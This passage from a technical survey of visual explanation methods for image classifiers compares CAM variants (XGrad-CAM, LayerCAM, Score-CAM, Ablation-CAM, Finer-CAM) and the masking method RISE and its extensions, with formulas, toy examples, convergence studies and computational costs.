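*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) objects that the earlier formulas lack a clear theoretical basis. It introduces XGrad-CAM, which derives the weights from two axioms. Sensitivity requires that the total a feature map adds to the heatmap equal the fall in the score when one removes that map. Conservation requires the totals of all the feature maps to add up to the score. One weight per feature map can't satisfy both exactly in every network, so XGrad-CAM uses an approximation:

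$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k} \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

XGrad-CAM's weight is still an average of the gradients, but cells with higher activations count for more. In the earlier example, the feature map has a gradient of 3 in the top left cell and −1 in the other three. If only the top left cell is active, Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of 0 and XGrad-CAM gives it a weight of 3. But if all four cells are equally active, XGrad-CAM's weight is also 0, because the negative gradients cancel the positive one.

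XGrad-CAM takes about as much computation as Grad-CAM. At the last layer of a ResNet, all the gradients within a feature map are equal, so the two methods give the same heatmap.

### Weights for single cells

Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM still multiply a whole feature map by one number. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, consider this a basic weakness, because later layers may use one part of a feature map and ignore another. Like HiResCAM, LayerCAM weights each cell by its own gradient, but it keeps only the positive gradients:

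$$L_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \right) A_{ij}^k \right)$$

For the feature map with four equally active cells, LayerCAM highlights the top left cell and leaves the others at zero.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to produce heatmaps from earlier layers, where the grids are finer. An early filter may respond to edges on both the train and the trees behind it, and a single weight for the whole feature map brightens or darkens both. LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight, so the edges of the train can stay bright while those of the trees go dark. According to *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023), this is why LayerCAM works at shallow layers and most related methods don't, though the gradients become noisy and discontinuous as networks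 get deeper. Jiang and colleagues combine heatmaps from several layers, so that the late ones locate the object and the early ones add detail.

LayerCAM has less to offer at the last layer of a ResNet, where it gives the CAM heatmap without the negatively weighted feature maps.

*SVD-Fusion CAM*, from November 2026, falls between using one weight per feature map and using a separate weight for every cell. It arranges the gradients in a table with a row for each cell and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces every column with its average, while HiResCAM keeps the whole table. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition to split the table into patterns, each combining a layout over the grid with a mixture of channels, and ranks them by how much of the gradient they account for. It keeps only the first few patterns, rebuilds the table from them and multiplies the feature maps by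 the result, cell by cell. The decomposition adds about 3% to the running time of Grad-CAM.

The paper proves that the leading pattern alone is always at least as close to the true gradients as Grad-CAM's averages are. HiResCAM uses the true gradients themselves, so no method can be closer to them. Yet the leading pattern localized tumours better on brain scans. Using one layer, the tumour received 2.19 times as much of the heatmap as it would if the heat were spread evenly, compared with 2.02 times for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. The leading pattern accounted for only about a third of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values), so the improvement over HiResCAM came from discarding information. This is a reason to use the method for finding tumours, but not for believing that its heatmaps are more faithful.

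*SVD-Fusion CAM* also proposes a rule for when to add an earlier layer. An object that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about $\rho H W$ cells of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. A tumour covering 2% of the image therefore occupies about one cell of a 7-by-7 grid, four of a 14-by-14 grid and sixteen of a 28-by-28 grid. The paper argues that an object needs to span about two cells in each direction, because a smaller one can fall between the centres of the cells, where the hottest points of an upsampled heatmap lie. In its experiments, adding a finer layer stopped helping when the object occupied between 3.3 and 4.5 cells of the last grid. The rule is practical for tumours of a known typical size. It is less useful for finding an unknown shortcut, because the size of the evidence isn't known in advance.

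### Measuring the score instead of the gradient

The methods so far all depend on gradients, which can be close to zero even for an important cue. One remedy, Integrated Grad-CAM, combines gradients taken at several points along a path of inputs, which requires extra backward passes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, do without gradients altogether. They upsample each feature map to the size of the image, rescale it so that its values run from 0 to 1, and use it as a mask. The class's output for the masked image then determines the weight of that feature map:

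$$\alpha_k^c = f_c(I \odot H_k) - f_c(I_0)$$

Here $H_k$ is the mask made from feature map $k$, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $I_0$ is a reference image, normally all black. RISE makes its masks at random.

Published versions of the formula vary. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies Score-CAM to speaker recognition, uses the probability as $f_c$ and leaves out the reference term. Leaving it out raises every weight by the same amount, which brightens places where many feature maps are active, regardless of what those maps respond to.

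A more basic difficulty is that Score-CAM tests the pixels under a feature map, not the feature map itself. Suppose the chimney map's mask uncovers the top left of the photograph, which also contains the locomotive's headlamp. If the headlamp raises the score for "train", Score-CAM gives the chimney map more weight. The rescaling can also exaggerate weak responses. A feature map whose values run from 0 to 0.01 produces the same mask as one with the same pattern running from 0 to 10. ScoreCAM++, which Eshghi and colleagues review, changes this step by using the tanh function to separate high values from low ones more sharply.

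Ablation-CAM, by Desai and Ramaswamy, tests the feature map directly. It sets one feature map to zero, records the new class score $S_c^{(-k)}$, and uses the relative drop as the weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(-k)}}{S_c}$$

In the small train example, the score is 1. Removing the chimney map lowers it to −1, a relative drop of 2, and removing the tyre map raises it to 2, a relative drop of −1. These relative drops equal CAM's weights for the two maps.

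The match with CAM's weights is partly a coincidence, because both feature maps in that example average 1. In a network with global average pooling, removing a feature map lowers the score by its CAM weight times its average. If the chimney cell held 8 instead of 4, the score would be 3 and the relative drops would be 4/3 and −1/3. The chimney map's weight would then be four times the size of the tyre map's, although the classifier's own weights would still be 2 and −1. Dividing each drop by the average of its feature map would give CAM's weights for any image. Dividing by the score also reverses the sign of every weight when the score is negative, so ReLU keeps the evidence against the class.

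Removing one feature map at a time can also miss redundant features. If two feature maps respond to wheels and either one is enough for the later layers, removing just one makes no difference, so both get a weight of zero. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, address this by averaging a feature map's effect over all combinations of the other feature maps. ResNet-50's 2,048 feature maps have more than $10^{600}$ combinations, so ShapleyCAM, which Cai proposed in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, estimates the values from the gradient and the Hessian, the table of second derivatives.

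Eshghi and colleagues point out that the user of ShapleyCAM must choose which quantity to divide among the feature maps. The choice matters because, in a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the second derivatives of the raw class score are zero almost everywhere, so the Hessian would add nothing. The Hessian can only make a difference if the user chooses a curved function of the scores, such as the probability.

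### Optimized weights and principal components

Opti-CAM searches for good weights instead of calculating them from a formula. It adds up the feature maps, turns the sum into a single mask and adjusts the weights until the masked image gets the highest possible class score:

$$\max_{\alpha} \; S_c\left( I \odot H\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big) \right)$$

where $H$ upsamples and rescales the sum. Each step of the search takes a forward and a backward pass, and every image needs a new search. The highest score may be above the original one, for instance if the mask hides something that counted against the class. The result then shows which part of the picture best represents the class to the network, and this need not be the part that produced the original score.

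Eigen-CAM uses neither gradients nor class scores. It computes the first principal component of the feature maps, which is the mixture of channels that captures the most activity in the grid, and displays it. In the train example, if the averages aren't subtracted first, this mixture is the chimney map, because that map contains the strongest activity. Eigen-CAM would highlight the chimney for both "train" and "car", even though the tyres would be the obvious evidence for "car". *SVD-Fusion CAM* confirms that Eigen-CAM's heatmaps hardly change when random numbers replace the weights of the classifier's final part. These heatmaps can help to find a prominent object but can't explain why the network preferred one class to another.

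A principal component also has an arbitrary sign. Reversing it turns bright areas dark, and ReLU then keeps the wrong part of the image. Related methods can have the same problem. *SVD-Fusion CAM* tested a simpler version of its method that depends on the sign, and the software returned the wrong sign for all the brain scans and 90.7% of the ordinary photographs.

GFR-CAM, another recent method in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, produces several components instead of one. It uses Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization to remove from each new component whatever overlaps with the earlier ones. A second object that the strongest component misses can then appear in its own heatmap.

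The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table lists the number of passes through the network needed to make one heatmap at the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, LayerCAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Eigen-CAM | 1 forward | 1 forward |
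| Ablation-CAM | 513 forward | 2,049 forward |
| Score-CAM | 514 forward | 2,050 forward |
| Opti-CAM | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | 1 forward and 1 backward per step |

The actual time difference can be smaller. *SVD-Fusion CAM* measured Score-CAM as only about eight times slower than the gradient methods, probably because a graphics processor can handle many masked images at once. Ablation-CAM can also save computation by rerunning only the layers after the feature maps, which in a ResNet are the pooling and linear layers.

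Other methods reduce the number of passes. Ablation-CAM++ removes feature maps in groups, and Cluster-CAM groups similar ones before scoring them. For CLIP, a network that matches images with text, gScoreCAM uses gradients to pick the most promising channels and scores only those, which makes it about eight times faster than Score-CAM. ReciproCAM masks positions in the feature maps instead of pixels in the image. A 7-by-7 grid has only 49 positions, and Eshghi and colleagues cite ReciproCAM as 148 times as fast as Score-CAM.

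### Why this class and not a similar one

All these methods except Eigen-CAM try to explain the output for one class. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Finer-CAM* that this is the wrong target when classes look alike. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds whose main visible difference is wing colour. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, Grad-CAM gave nearly the same heatmap for both species, centred on the body. The blue body raises the scores for both species.

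Finer-CAM takes the gradient of a difference between two scores, $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is the similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Because gradients of a difference can be subtracted term by term, the new weights are

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma \, \alpha_k^d$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is Grad-CAM. The same change of target works for LayerCAM and Score-CAM.

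Suppose the rival of "train" is "steamboat", with a weight of 2 for the chimney map and −2 for the tyre map. The weights for "train" are 2 and −1. With $\gamma = 1$, the differences are 0 and 1, so the heatmap moves from the chimney to the tyres:

$$0 \cdot A^1 + 1 \cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The chimney is not highlighted because it supports both classes equally. The tyres are highlighted because, although they lower the score for "train", they lower the score for "steamboat" more. A reader who took this for an ordinary heatmap would wrongly conclude that the tyres support "train".

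However, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 by default. The weights in the example are then 0.8 and 0.2, so the chimney cell has a value of 3.2, each tyre cell has 0.4, and the hottest spot stays on the chimney. Comparing classes with $\gamma = 1$ has the advantage that any amount added to a feature map's weight for every class cancels out of the heatmap. This advantage is partly lost below 1, and at 0.6 two fifths of the added amount remains.

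The parts that Finer-CAM highlights also depend on which class it compares against. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing when comparing against the Patagonian sierra finch, the head when comparing against the canary, and the back when comparing against the bananaquit. By default, Zhang and colleagues average the results for the three most similar classes. They average before applying ReLU, because subtracting finished heatmaps from each other gave noisy results.

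To test Finer-CAM, Zhang and colleagues hid the hottest 5% of pixels and measured how far the class's lead in probability over its closest rival shrank. On a collection of 525 bird species, the lead shrank by 0.192 with Finer-CAM and by 0.174 with Grad-CAM. The ordinary deletion score, which ignores the rival, barely differed between the two methods. The improvement is real, but they acknowledge that comparing a class with its closest rival optimizes this measure directly.

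### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, but one can arrange their internal values in the same form. A typical one cuts a 224-by-224 image into 14 rows of 14 patches and represents each patch by a token, a list of perhaps 768 numbers. Putting the tokens back in their patches' positions gives 768 grids of 14 by 14 cells, which Grad-CAM can weight like feature maps. Many transformers compute the answer from an additional class token, which has no position in the image. In these networks, the patch tokens that leave the last block don't affect the answer, so their gradients are zero and the user has to take the tokens from an earlier point. Eshghi and colleagues warn that the change from feature maps to tokens is "not cosmetic". Convolution combines neighbouring cells, while attention, the operation that connects the tokens, can carry information between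 any two patches in a single step, so a hot cell may get its value from a distant part of the image. Some of the methods they review instead trace relevance back through the attention layers, which requires a procedure designed for the particular type of transformer.

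## How randomized input sampling makes a heatmap

CAM and its variants use a network's internal values, so someone has to adapt them to each type of network. RISE only has to run the classifier on altered copies of the image, so it also works on a classifier hosted on another company's server. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average class probability over the runs in which that pixel stayed visible.

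### From definition to formula

Let $M$ be a random mask of zeros and ones, and let $P_c(I \odot M)$ be the probability that the classifier gives class $c$ for the masked image. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the expected probability over all masks that keep it:

$$S_c(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[ P_c(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \right]$$

If the pixel matters, the probability should tend to be higher when it is visible. Writing the expectation as a sum over every possible mask $m$ gives

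$$S_c(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_m P_c(I \odot m) \, m(\lambda) \, \Pr[M = m]$$

The factor $m(\lambda)$ is 1 for masks that keep the pixel and 0 for the rest, so only the masks that keep it add to the sum. Dividing by the probability that a mask keeps the pixel turns this sum into an average over those masks. That probability equals $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$ because $M(\lambda)$ is always 0 or 1.

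There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws $N$ at random:

$$S_c(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} P_c(I \odot M_i) \, M_i(\lambda)$$

In practice, the program multiplies each mask by the probability the classifier gives for the masked image, adds up the results and divides by the expected number of masks that show a given pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this a Monte Carlo estimator, meaning that it estimates the full average from a random sample. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) omits $\mathbb{E}[M]$ from the formula. This changes the scale of the heatmap but not its pattern, because $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the same for every pixel.

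Each run returns the probabilities of all classes, so one set of runs is enough to make a heatmap for every class.

### An example with four cells

Suppose an image has four cells, a, b, c and d, and each stays visible with probability 1/2, independently of the others. There are only 16 possible masks, so we can calculate the scores exactly.

Suppose first that the classifier gives "train" a probability of 0.9 whenever a is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Cell a then scores 0.9. Cell c has no effect on the probability, but half of the masks that keep c also keep a, so c scores (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Cells b and d score 0.5 for the same reason.

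Now suppose that a and b each contain a wheel and that either wheel is enough. Then a and b both score 0.9. At least one wheel is visible in three quarters of the masks that keep c, and the same is true for d, so c and d each score 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A sliding patch misses both wheels because hiding only one leaves the score unchanged. RISE finds them because some of its masks hide both.

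If the classifier needs both wheels, cell a scores only 0.5, because cell b is hidden in half of the masks that keep cell a. Cells c and d each score 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

| What the classifier needs | RISE score of a | RISE score of b | RISE score of c and d | Fall in probability when a alone is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| a or b | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
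| a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Cells a and b score 0.2 more than the other cells both when either wheel is enough and when both are necessary. Min-max rescaling therefore produces the same heatmap for both cases, although losing one wheel would affect the two classifiers very differently. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes this as a remaining weakness of masking methods, which usually reduce everything they measure to one score per region.

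An irrelevant cell's score is the classifier's average output over all masks. This average varies from image to image, so a reader can't tell from the heatmap values alone which pixels are neutral. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) shows one RISE heatmap with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and another from 0.375 to 0.550.

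This can be misleading when part of the image is evidence against the class. Suppose the probability is 0.1 whenever d is visible and 0.9 otherwise. Cell d then scores 0.1 and the others score 0.5. After min-max rescaling, a, b and c all appear in the hottest colour, although they have no effect on the probability.

Hatakeyama and colleagues correct this by subtracting the average probability when the pixel is hidden:

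$$S'_c(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[P_c \mid M(\lambda)=1] - \mathbb{E}[P_c \mid M(\lambda)=0] = \frac{S_c(\lambda) - \bar{P}_c}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of keeping a pixel and $\bar{P}_c$ is the average output over all masks. They prove that a pixel with no effect now gets exactly zero. In the last example, d gets −0.8 and the other cells get 0. The right-hand side shows that the correction only shifts and stretches the RISE heatmap, so the pixels stay in the same order. It also needs no extra runs, so there seems to be little reason to leave it out.

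### How RISE draws its masks

For a 224-by-224 image, Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask in three steps:

1. Fill a grid of 7 by 7 cells with ones and zeros by flipping a fair coin for each cell.
2. Stretch the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation.
3. Cut a 224-by-224 window out of it at a random position.

The size of 256 comes from dividing each side of the image into 7 blocks of 32 pixels and adding one extra block, which leaves room to shift the window by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

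Choosing independently whether to hide each pixel would allow $2^{50{,}176}$ different masks, while the coarse grid allows $2^{49}$, about 560 trillion. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a good estimate requires more samples when there are more possible masks. A single pixel also hardly affects the output, so its contribution would be lost among the random effects of the other 50,175. Petsiuk and colleagues also warn that hiding pixels independently can change the output sharply for reasons unrelated to the content of the picture, since classifiers are sensitive to certain small changes in pixel values.

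Interpolation gives the hidden regions soft borders, which avoids the sharp edges of a grey patch and makes the heatmap smooth. The random shift varies the position of the borders from mask to mask. Without it, every mask would divide the image along the same lines, and the heatmap would show the grid.

The finished masks contain values between 0 and 1, and a half-dimmed pixel counts as half visible in the sum. Because the original definition assumes that a pixel is either visible or hidden, it holds only approximately for these masks. After stretching, each coin flip controls a patch about 37 pixels wide, so RISE can't separate details much smaller than this.

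Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) point out in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* that RISE applies the mask after the image is preprocessed. For their ResNet-50, preprocessing subtracts an average colour, so a mask value of 0 turns a pixel that average colour rather than black.

### Sampling error

With 4,000 masks and a keep probability of 1/2, each pixel is visible in about 2,000 masks. If the outputs for those masks have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is 0.3/√2000, or about 0.007. Halving this error takes four times as many masks.

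RISE's formula adds error of its own because it divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel instead of the actual number. With 4,000 masks of zeros and ones, the actual number typically differs from the expected 2,000 by about 32, or 1.6%. Suppose a classifier returned 0.9 for every masked image. No pixel would matter, yet the scores would scatter around 0.9 by about 0.014. Dividing by the actual number would give exactly 0.9 everywhere. The scatter is smaller for interpolated masks, whose values vary less, but it still grows with the average output, so it is worst for images that the classifier easily recognises even with half the picture hidden.

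Brunke and colleagues tested how often the heatmaps converge. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they ran RISE on ResNet-50 three times with independent sets of up to 32,768 masks, about four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues had used. They counted an image's heatmap as converged if the distance between the three heatmaps fell below a threshold. Only 389 of the 1,000 images met this criterion.

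That number depends heavily on the threshold because many images lie close to it. Brunke and colleagues set the threshold at the peak of the histogram of distances and checked by eye that it gave good results. Still, the experiment shows that independent runs can disagree visibly, even with far more masks than most users can practically use.

One of the photographs whose heatmaps failed to converge shows several goldfish. Brunke and colleagues suggest that at least one fish is almost always visible when half the image is hidden, so the probability stays high for every mask. The real differences between pixels are then small, while the error from dividing by the expected number is large. With a keep probability of 0.1, the three heatmaps did converge, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768.

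In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) measured convergence by comparing RISE heatmaps for 500 images with the ones RISE produced after 10,000 masks. The rank correlation was 0.65 after 1,000 masks and only 0.73 after 7,000. Rank correlation counts every pixel, including irrelevant ones whose order is mostly noise, so these figures probably understate how stable the hottest region is.

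Petsiuk and colleagues found almost no difference between three runs in their own tests, but they compared scores averaged over a whole dataset. Such averages can be stable even if individual heatmaps aren't. The researchers acknowledge that some heatmaps are noisy.

Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, tested whether RISE heatmaps converge as masks are added, using Aurora, a weather forecasting model. They masked one input variable at a time, such as humidity, and replaced the hidden areas with a smoothed copy. The average correlation between heatmaps from independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. Their grid had 18 by 36 cells, so even the largest set had fewer than two masks per cell. RISE usually has more than 80, with 4,000 masks on a 7-by-7 grid. The result therefore shows that RISE is noisy with few masks per cell, but doesn't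 measure its noise at the usual settings.

Koprolin and colleagues also replaced RISE's formula. They subtracted the average output from each output and the average mask from each mask, then calculated how strongly the two vary together. This removes the error from unequal visibility described above. The correction is essential for forecasts because a temperature in kelvin is a large number that masking barely changes, and small differences in how often each cell was visible would otherwise outweigh the effect of masking.

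### Cost

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, with one forward pass for each mask. Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass per heatmap. On ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues measured 13.19 seconds for a RISE heatmap, nearly 900 times the 0.015 seconds for a Grad-CAM heatmap. RISE's forward passes don't depend on each other, so users with more hardware can run more of them in parallel.

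The amount of computation is a greater problem for very large images. A single scan of tissue can contain billions of pixels, and in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) name the thousands of passes per slide as one of the main practical obstacles to using RISE on these scans.

In return, users get a method that works the same way on every network. Brunke and colleagues give the example of a car maker that has to check a supplier's classifier without access to its weights. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses RISE, with 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid, as a control when comparing explanations of different types of network. If a method designed for one type of network outperforms RISE, the paper attributes the advantage to how well that method fits the network. That inference assumes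 that sampling noise isn't worsening RISE's performance, which the convergence results give some reason to doubt.

### Grid size, keep probability and fill value

A finer grid can show smaller details but needs more masks. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that heatmaps from grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side typically settled quickly but were imprecise. With more than 12 cells per side, they were noisy unless the user drew over 10,000 masks. Brunke and colleagues tried grids with 3 to 7 cells per side and found that finer ones produced more distinct peaks on individual objects. With finer grids, heatmaps from independent runs differed more for a photograph of a Yorkshire terrier but less for a photograph of a pug.

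No single grid size suits objects of very different sizes, and Petsiuk and colleagues report that noisy heatmaps are especially common for images containing such a mix. If an object is only 10 pixels wide, the pixels beside it are visible in almost the same masks and get almost the same score, so the hot spot is much larger than the object. A large object covers many cells, and the effect of each may be small and hard to tell from noise. In the failures that Petsiuk and colleagues show, RISE found the important features but also left spurious patches in the background.

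The keep probability affects which combinations of features remain visible in the masked images. A low value helped with the goldfish because most masks showed few fish. But suppose the classifier needs four particular cells to be visible together. On average, one mask in 16 shows all four at a keep probability of 1/2, but only one in 10,000 does at 0.1, so a set of 8,000 masks may contain none.

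A low keep probability can also waste runs. On a 3-by-3 grid with a keep probability of 0.1, about 39% of the random grids hide every cell. Sakowicz changed the mask generator so that every mask hides some cells and shows others. The change makes no difference with the usual 7-by-7 grid and a fair coin, because those settings almost never hide every cell.

The fill value can change the heatmap even when there is little sampling noise. Brunke and colleagues compared black, grey, white, the average colour and a blurred copy of the image, using 16,384 masks and only images whose heatmaps had converged. For one photograph of a bird, RISE highlighted the left wing with one fill value and the feet with another. In a picture of several people, the number of people highlighted changed. These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

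Some dependence on the fill value is unavoidable, because replacing a region with white tests something different from blurring it. A blurred region keeps its rough colour and brightness, so a classifier that relies on colour may hardly react. Innani and colleagues warn that blank patches look like nothing found in real tissue and distort the heatmaps of tissue images. Brunke and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't use current masking methods in practice. A more moderate response would be to repeat RISE with a second fill value and a second set of masks, and to trust only what appears in all the heatmaps, though this multiplies an already large amount of computation.

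### RISE and LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), an earlier black-box method by Ribeiro and colleagues, also hides random parts of an image. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and hides random sets of them. According to *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), LIME then fits a simple model, such as a linear one, that approximates the classifier's behaviour near the original image. Each superpixel's coefficient in this model is its importance.

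Superpixels follow visible edges, so LIME's heatmaps have sharp outlines, but a separate program, not the classifier, divides the image into superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may not match the regions that matter. If one superpixel contains both a wheel and part of the track, LIME can't show which one the classifier used. Hatakeyama and colleagues add that the explanation can change when the same image is divided differently. RISE avoids this step by using shifted grids that don't depend on the image's content.

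RISE and LIME use similar calculations. If each part of an image is hidden independently and every masked image counts equally, a part's coefficient in the best linear fit to the classifier's output is the average output with the part visible minus the average output with it hidden. This difference is the corrected RISE score of Hatakeyama and colleagues, and it is closely related to the Shapley value. LIME differs mainly in using superpixels and in giving more weight to masked images close to the original.

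In the four-cell example, a linear fit misses how the wheels combine. When either wheel is enough, the best fit starts at 0.3 and adds 0.4 for each visible wheel. With both wheels visible, it predicts an impossible probability of 1.1, while the classifier gives 0.9. RISE never makes such a prediction, but its scores leave out the same information.

### Captions, detectors and colours

RISE can explain any number that a system computes from an image. For a network that writes captions one word at a time, Petsiuk and colleagues explained the probability of the next word, given the image and the words so far. They made separate heatmaps for "horse" and "carriage" in a caption about a horse and carriage on a city street. The user can also supply the words, and the researchers made another heatmap for "white", which the caption didn't contain.

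Object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around objects, need more adaptation. A detector returns many boxes, and these move when part of the image is hidden, so there is no single output to follow. D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced, measures how well the detector can still find a chosen target box $d_t$. It compares the target with every box $d_j$ from the masked image:

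$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\| \, \|P_j\|} \cdot O_j$$

The IoU term is the area that the boxes $L_t$ and $L_j$ share, divided by the total area they cover. The second factor compares their class probabilities, and $O_j$ is the detector's confidence that the new box contains any object. The similarity is the product of these three factors, so values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.36. A box with the right label in the wrong place therefore gets a low similarity. The highest similarity among all the boxes becomes the weight of the mask, in place of RISE's class probability.

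The target can also be a box that a user draws around an object the detector missed, to see which parts of the image would support that detection. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues point out that gradient methods can't do this, because they have no output to start from.

With 5,000 masks on a 16-by-16 grid, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image to make heatmaps for all detected objects with the detector YOLOv3, and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. Heatmaps from a 30-by-30 grid had more speckles. The review of explanations for object detectors in *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) also covers two later methods, D-CLOSE and BODEM. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* extends another masking method, MFPP, to detectors. It notes that RISE and LIME in their original forms can explain a detector's label but not the position of its box.

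Hatakeyama and colleagues developed MC-RISE, a variant of RISE that paints each hidden cell a colour drawn at random from a fixed set and makes one heatmap per colour. A pixel's value is the average probability when it has that colour minus the average when it is left unpainted. For a stop sign, they conclude that red near the edge of the sign contributes much more than the other colours do. An ordinary RISE heatmap would show that the edge matters but not that its colour does. MC-RISE needs more samples to provide this detail, because each colour appears in fewer masks. If half the cells are painted and there are five colours, each pixel has a given colour in only a tenth of the masks.

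### Better masks and fewer runs

Sakowicz's VRISE replaces the square cells with irregular polygons. It scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which divides the image into a Voronoi mesh. It then hides random polygons and blurs their edges. It uses many different meshes so that the image isn't always divided in the same places. The aim was to outline objects more precisely, especially with large cells. Sakowicz describes the gain on deletion and insertion scores as modest but consistent, with a greater improvement for images with several objects of the same class.

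Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, avoid using a fill value. A vision transformer can process any number of tokens, so their method, TIS, removes some of them. It removes them after the network has added each patch's position, so the remaining tokens keep their position information. This adds nothing artificial to the image, but a partial image may still be unusual input for a network trained on complete ones.

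TIS chooses tokens by their activations rather than at random. It collects the activations from all the layers, groups them into 1,024 patterns over the image, and for each pattern keeps the 98 of 196 tokens with the highest values. Because it uses these activations, it is not a black-box method and has more in common with Score-CAM. TIS weights each pattern by the class probability and divides each token's total by the number of times that token was kept, which avoids the extra error in RISE's formula. Englebert and colleagues report good results with as few as 128 masks, and each run is faster because the network processes only half the tokens.

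They also noticed a problem that can arise whenever a method uses the probability. For a photograph of a kite (the bird), the network gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" 0.0004. The heatmap for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, but the one for "kite" highlighted the background. When they used the class score instead, the heatmap for "kite" also highlighted the bird, but the heatmaps differed less between classes.

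Fel and colleagues kept the black-box approach and looked for more efficient sampling. Their method uses Sobol indices, a tool from the study of how physical models depend on their inputs. Each index measures the share of the variation in the output that comes from varying a region. The first-order index counts only the region's own effect, while the total index also includes its interactions with other regions.

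In the four-cell example, if only a matters, its first-order and total indices are both 1. If either wheel is enough, each wheel has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3, and the gap shows that the wheels interact. The indices are the same if both wheels are necessary, so they can't distinguish between these two kinds of interaction.

Fel and colleagues use an 11-by-11 grid and fade each cell by a random amount instead of showing or hiding it. They draw these amounts from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, which spreads the samples more evenly than random sampling does. The 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs took 6.38 seconds on ResNet-50, about half the time of RISE. The heatmaps also settled faster, reaching a rank correlation of 0.97 with their own 10,000-run version after 7,000 runs.

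A region's share of the variation doesn't show whether the region raises or lowers the output, so this method highlights evidence for and against the class in the same way. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version that hides each region once in the full image and checks whether the output rises or falls. This version has the same weakness as the sliding patch. If either of two wheels is enough to identify the class, hiding one barely changes the output, and the sign depends on tiny differences that have little to do with the wheel.

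In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) replace the share of variation with a general measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. This criterion measures how strongly the output depends on whether a region is visible, even when the relationship isn't a simple rise or fall in the average. They report that the method is up to eight times as fast as the best earlier black-box methods and equally faithful by their measures. An extension scores pairs of regions, so it can identify which ones act together.

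## What mathematical analysis proves about the heatmaps

For some networks, one can prove from the formulas alone whether a heatmap divides the class score exactly among the cells of the last feature maps. For RISE, one can derive what each heatmap value means in terms of hiding and showing a cell. These proofs hold for every image, but only for classifiers and masks that meet their conditions.

### The fault in Grad-CAM's averaging

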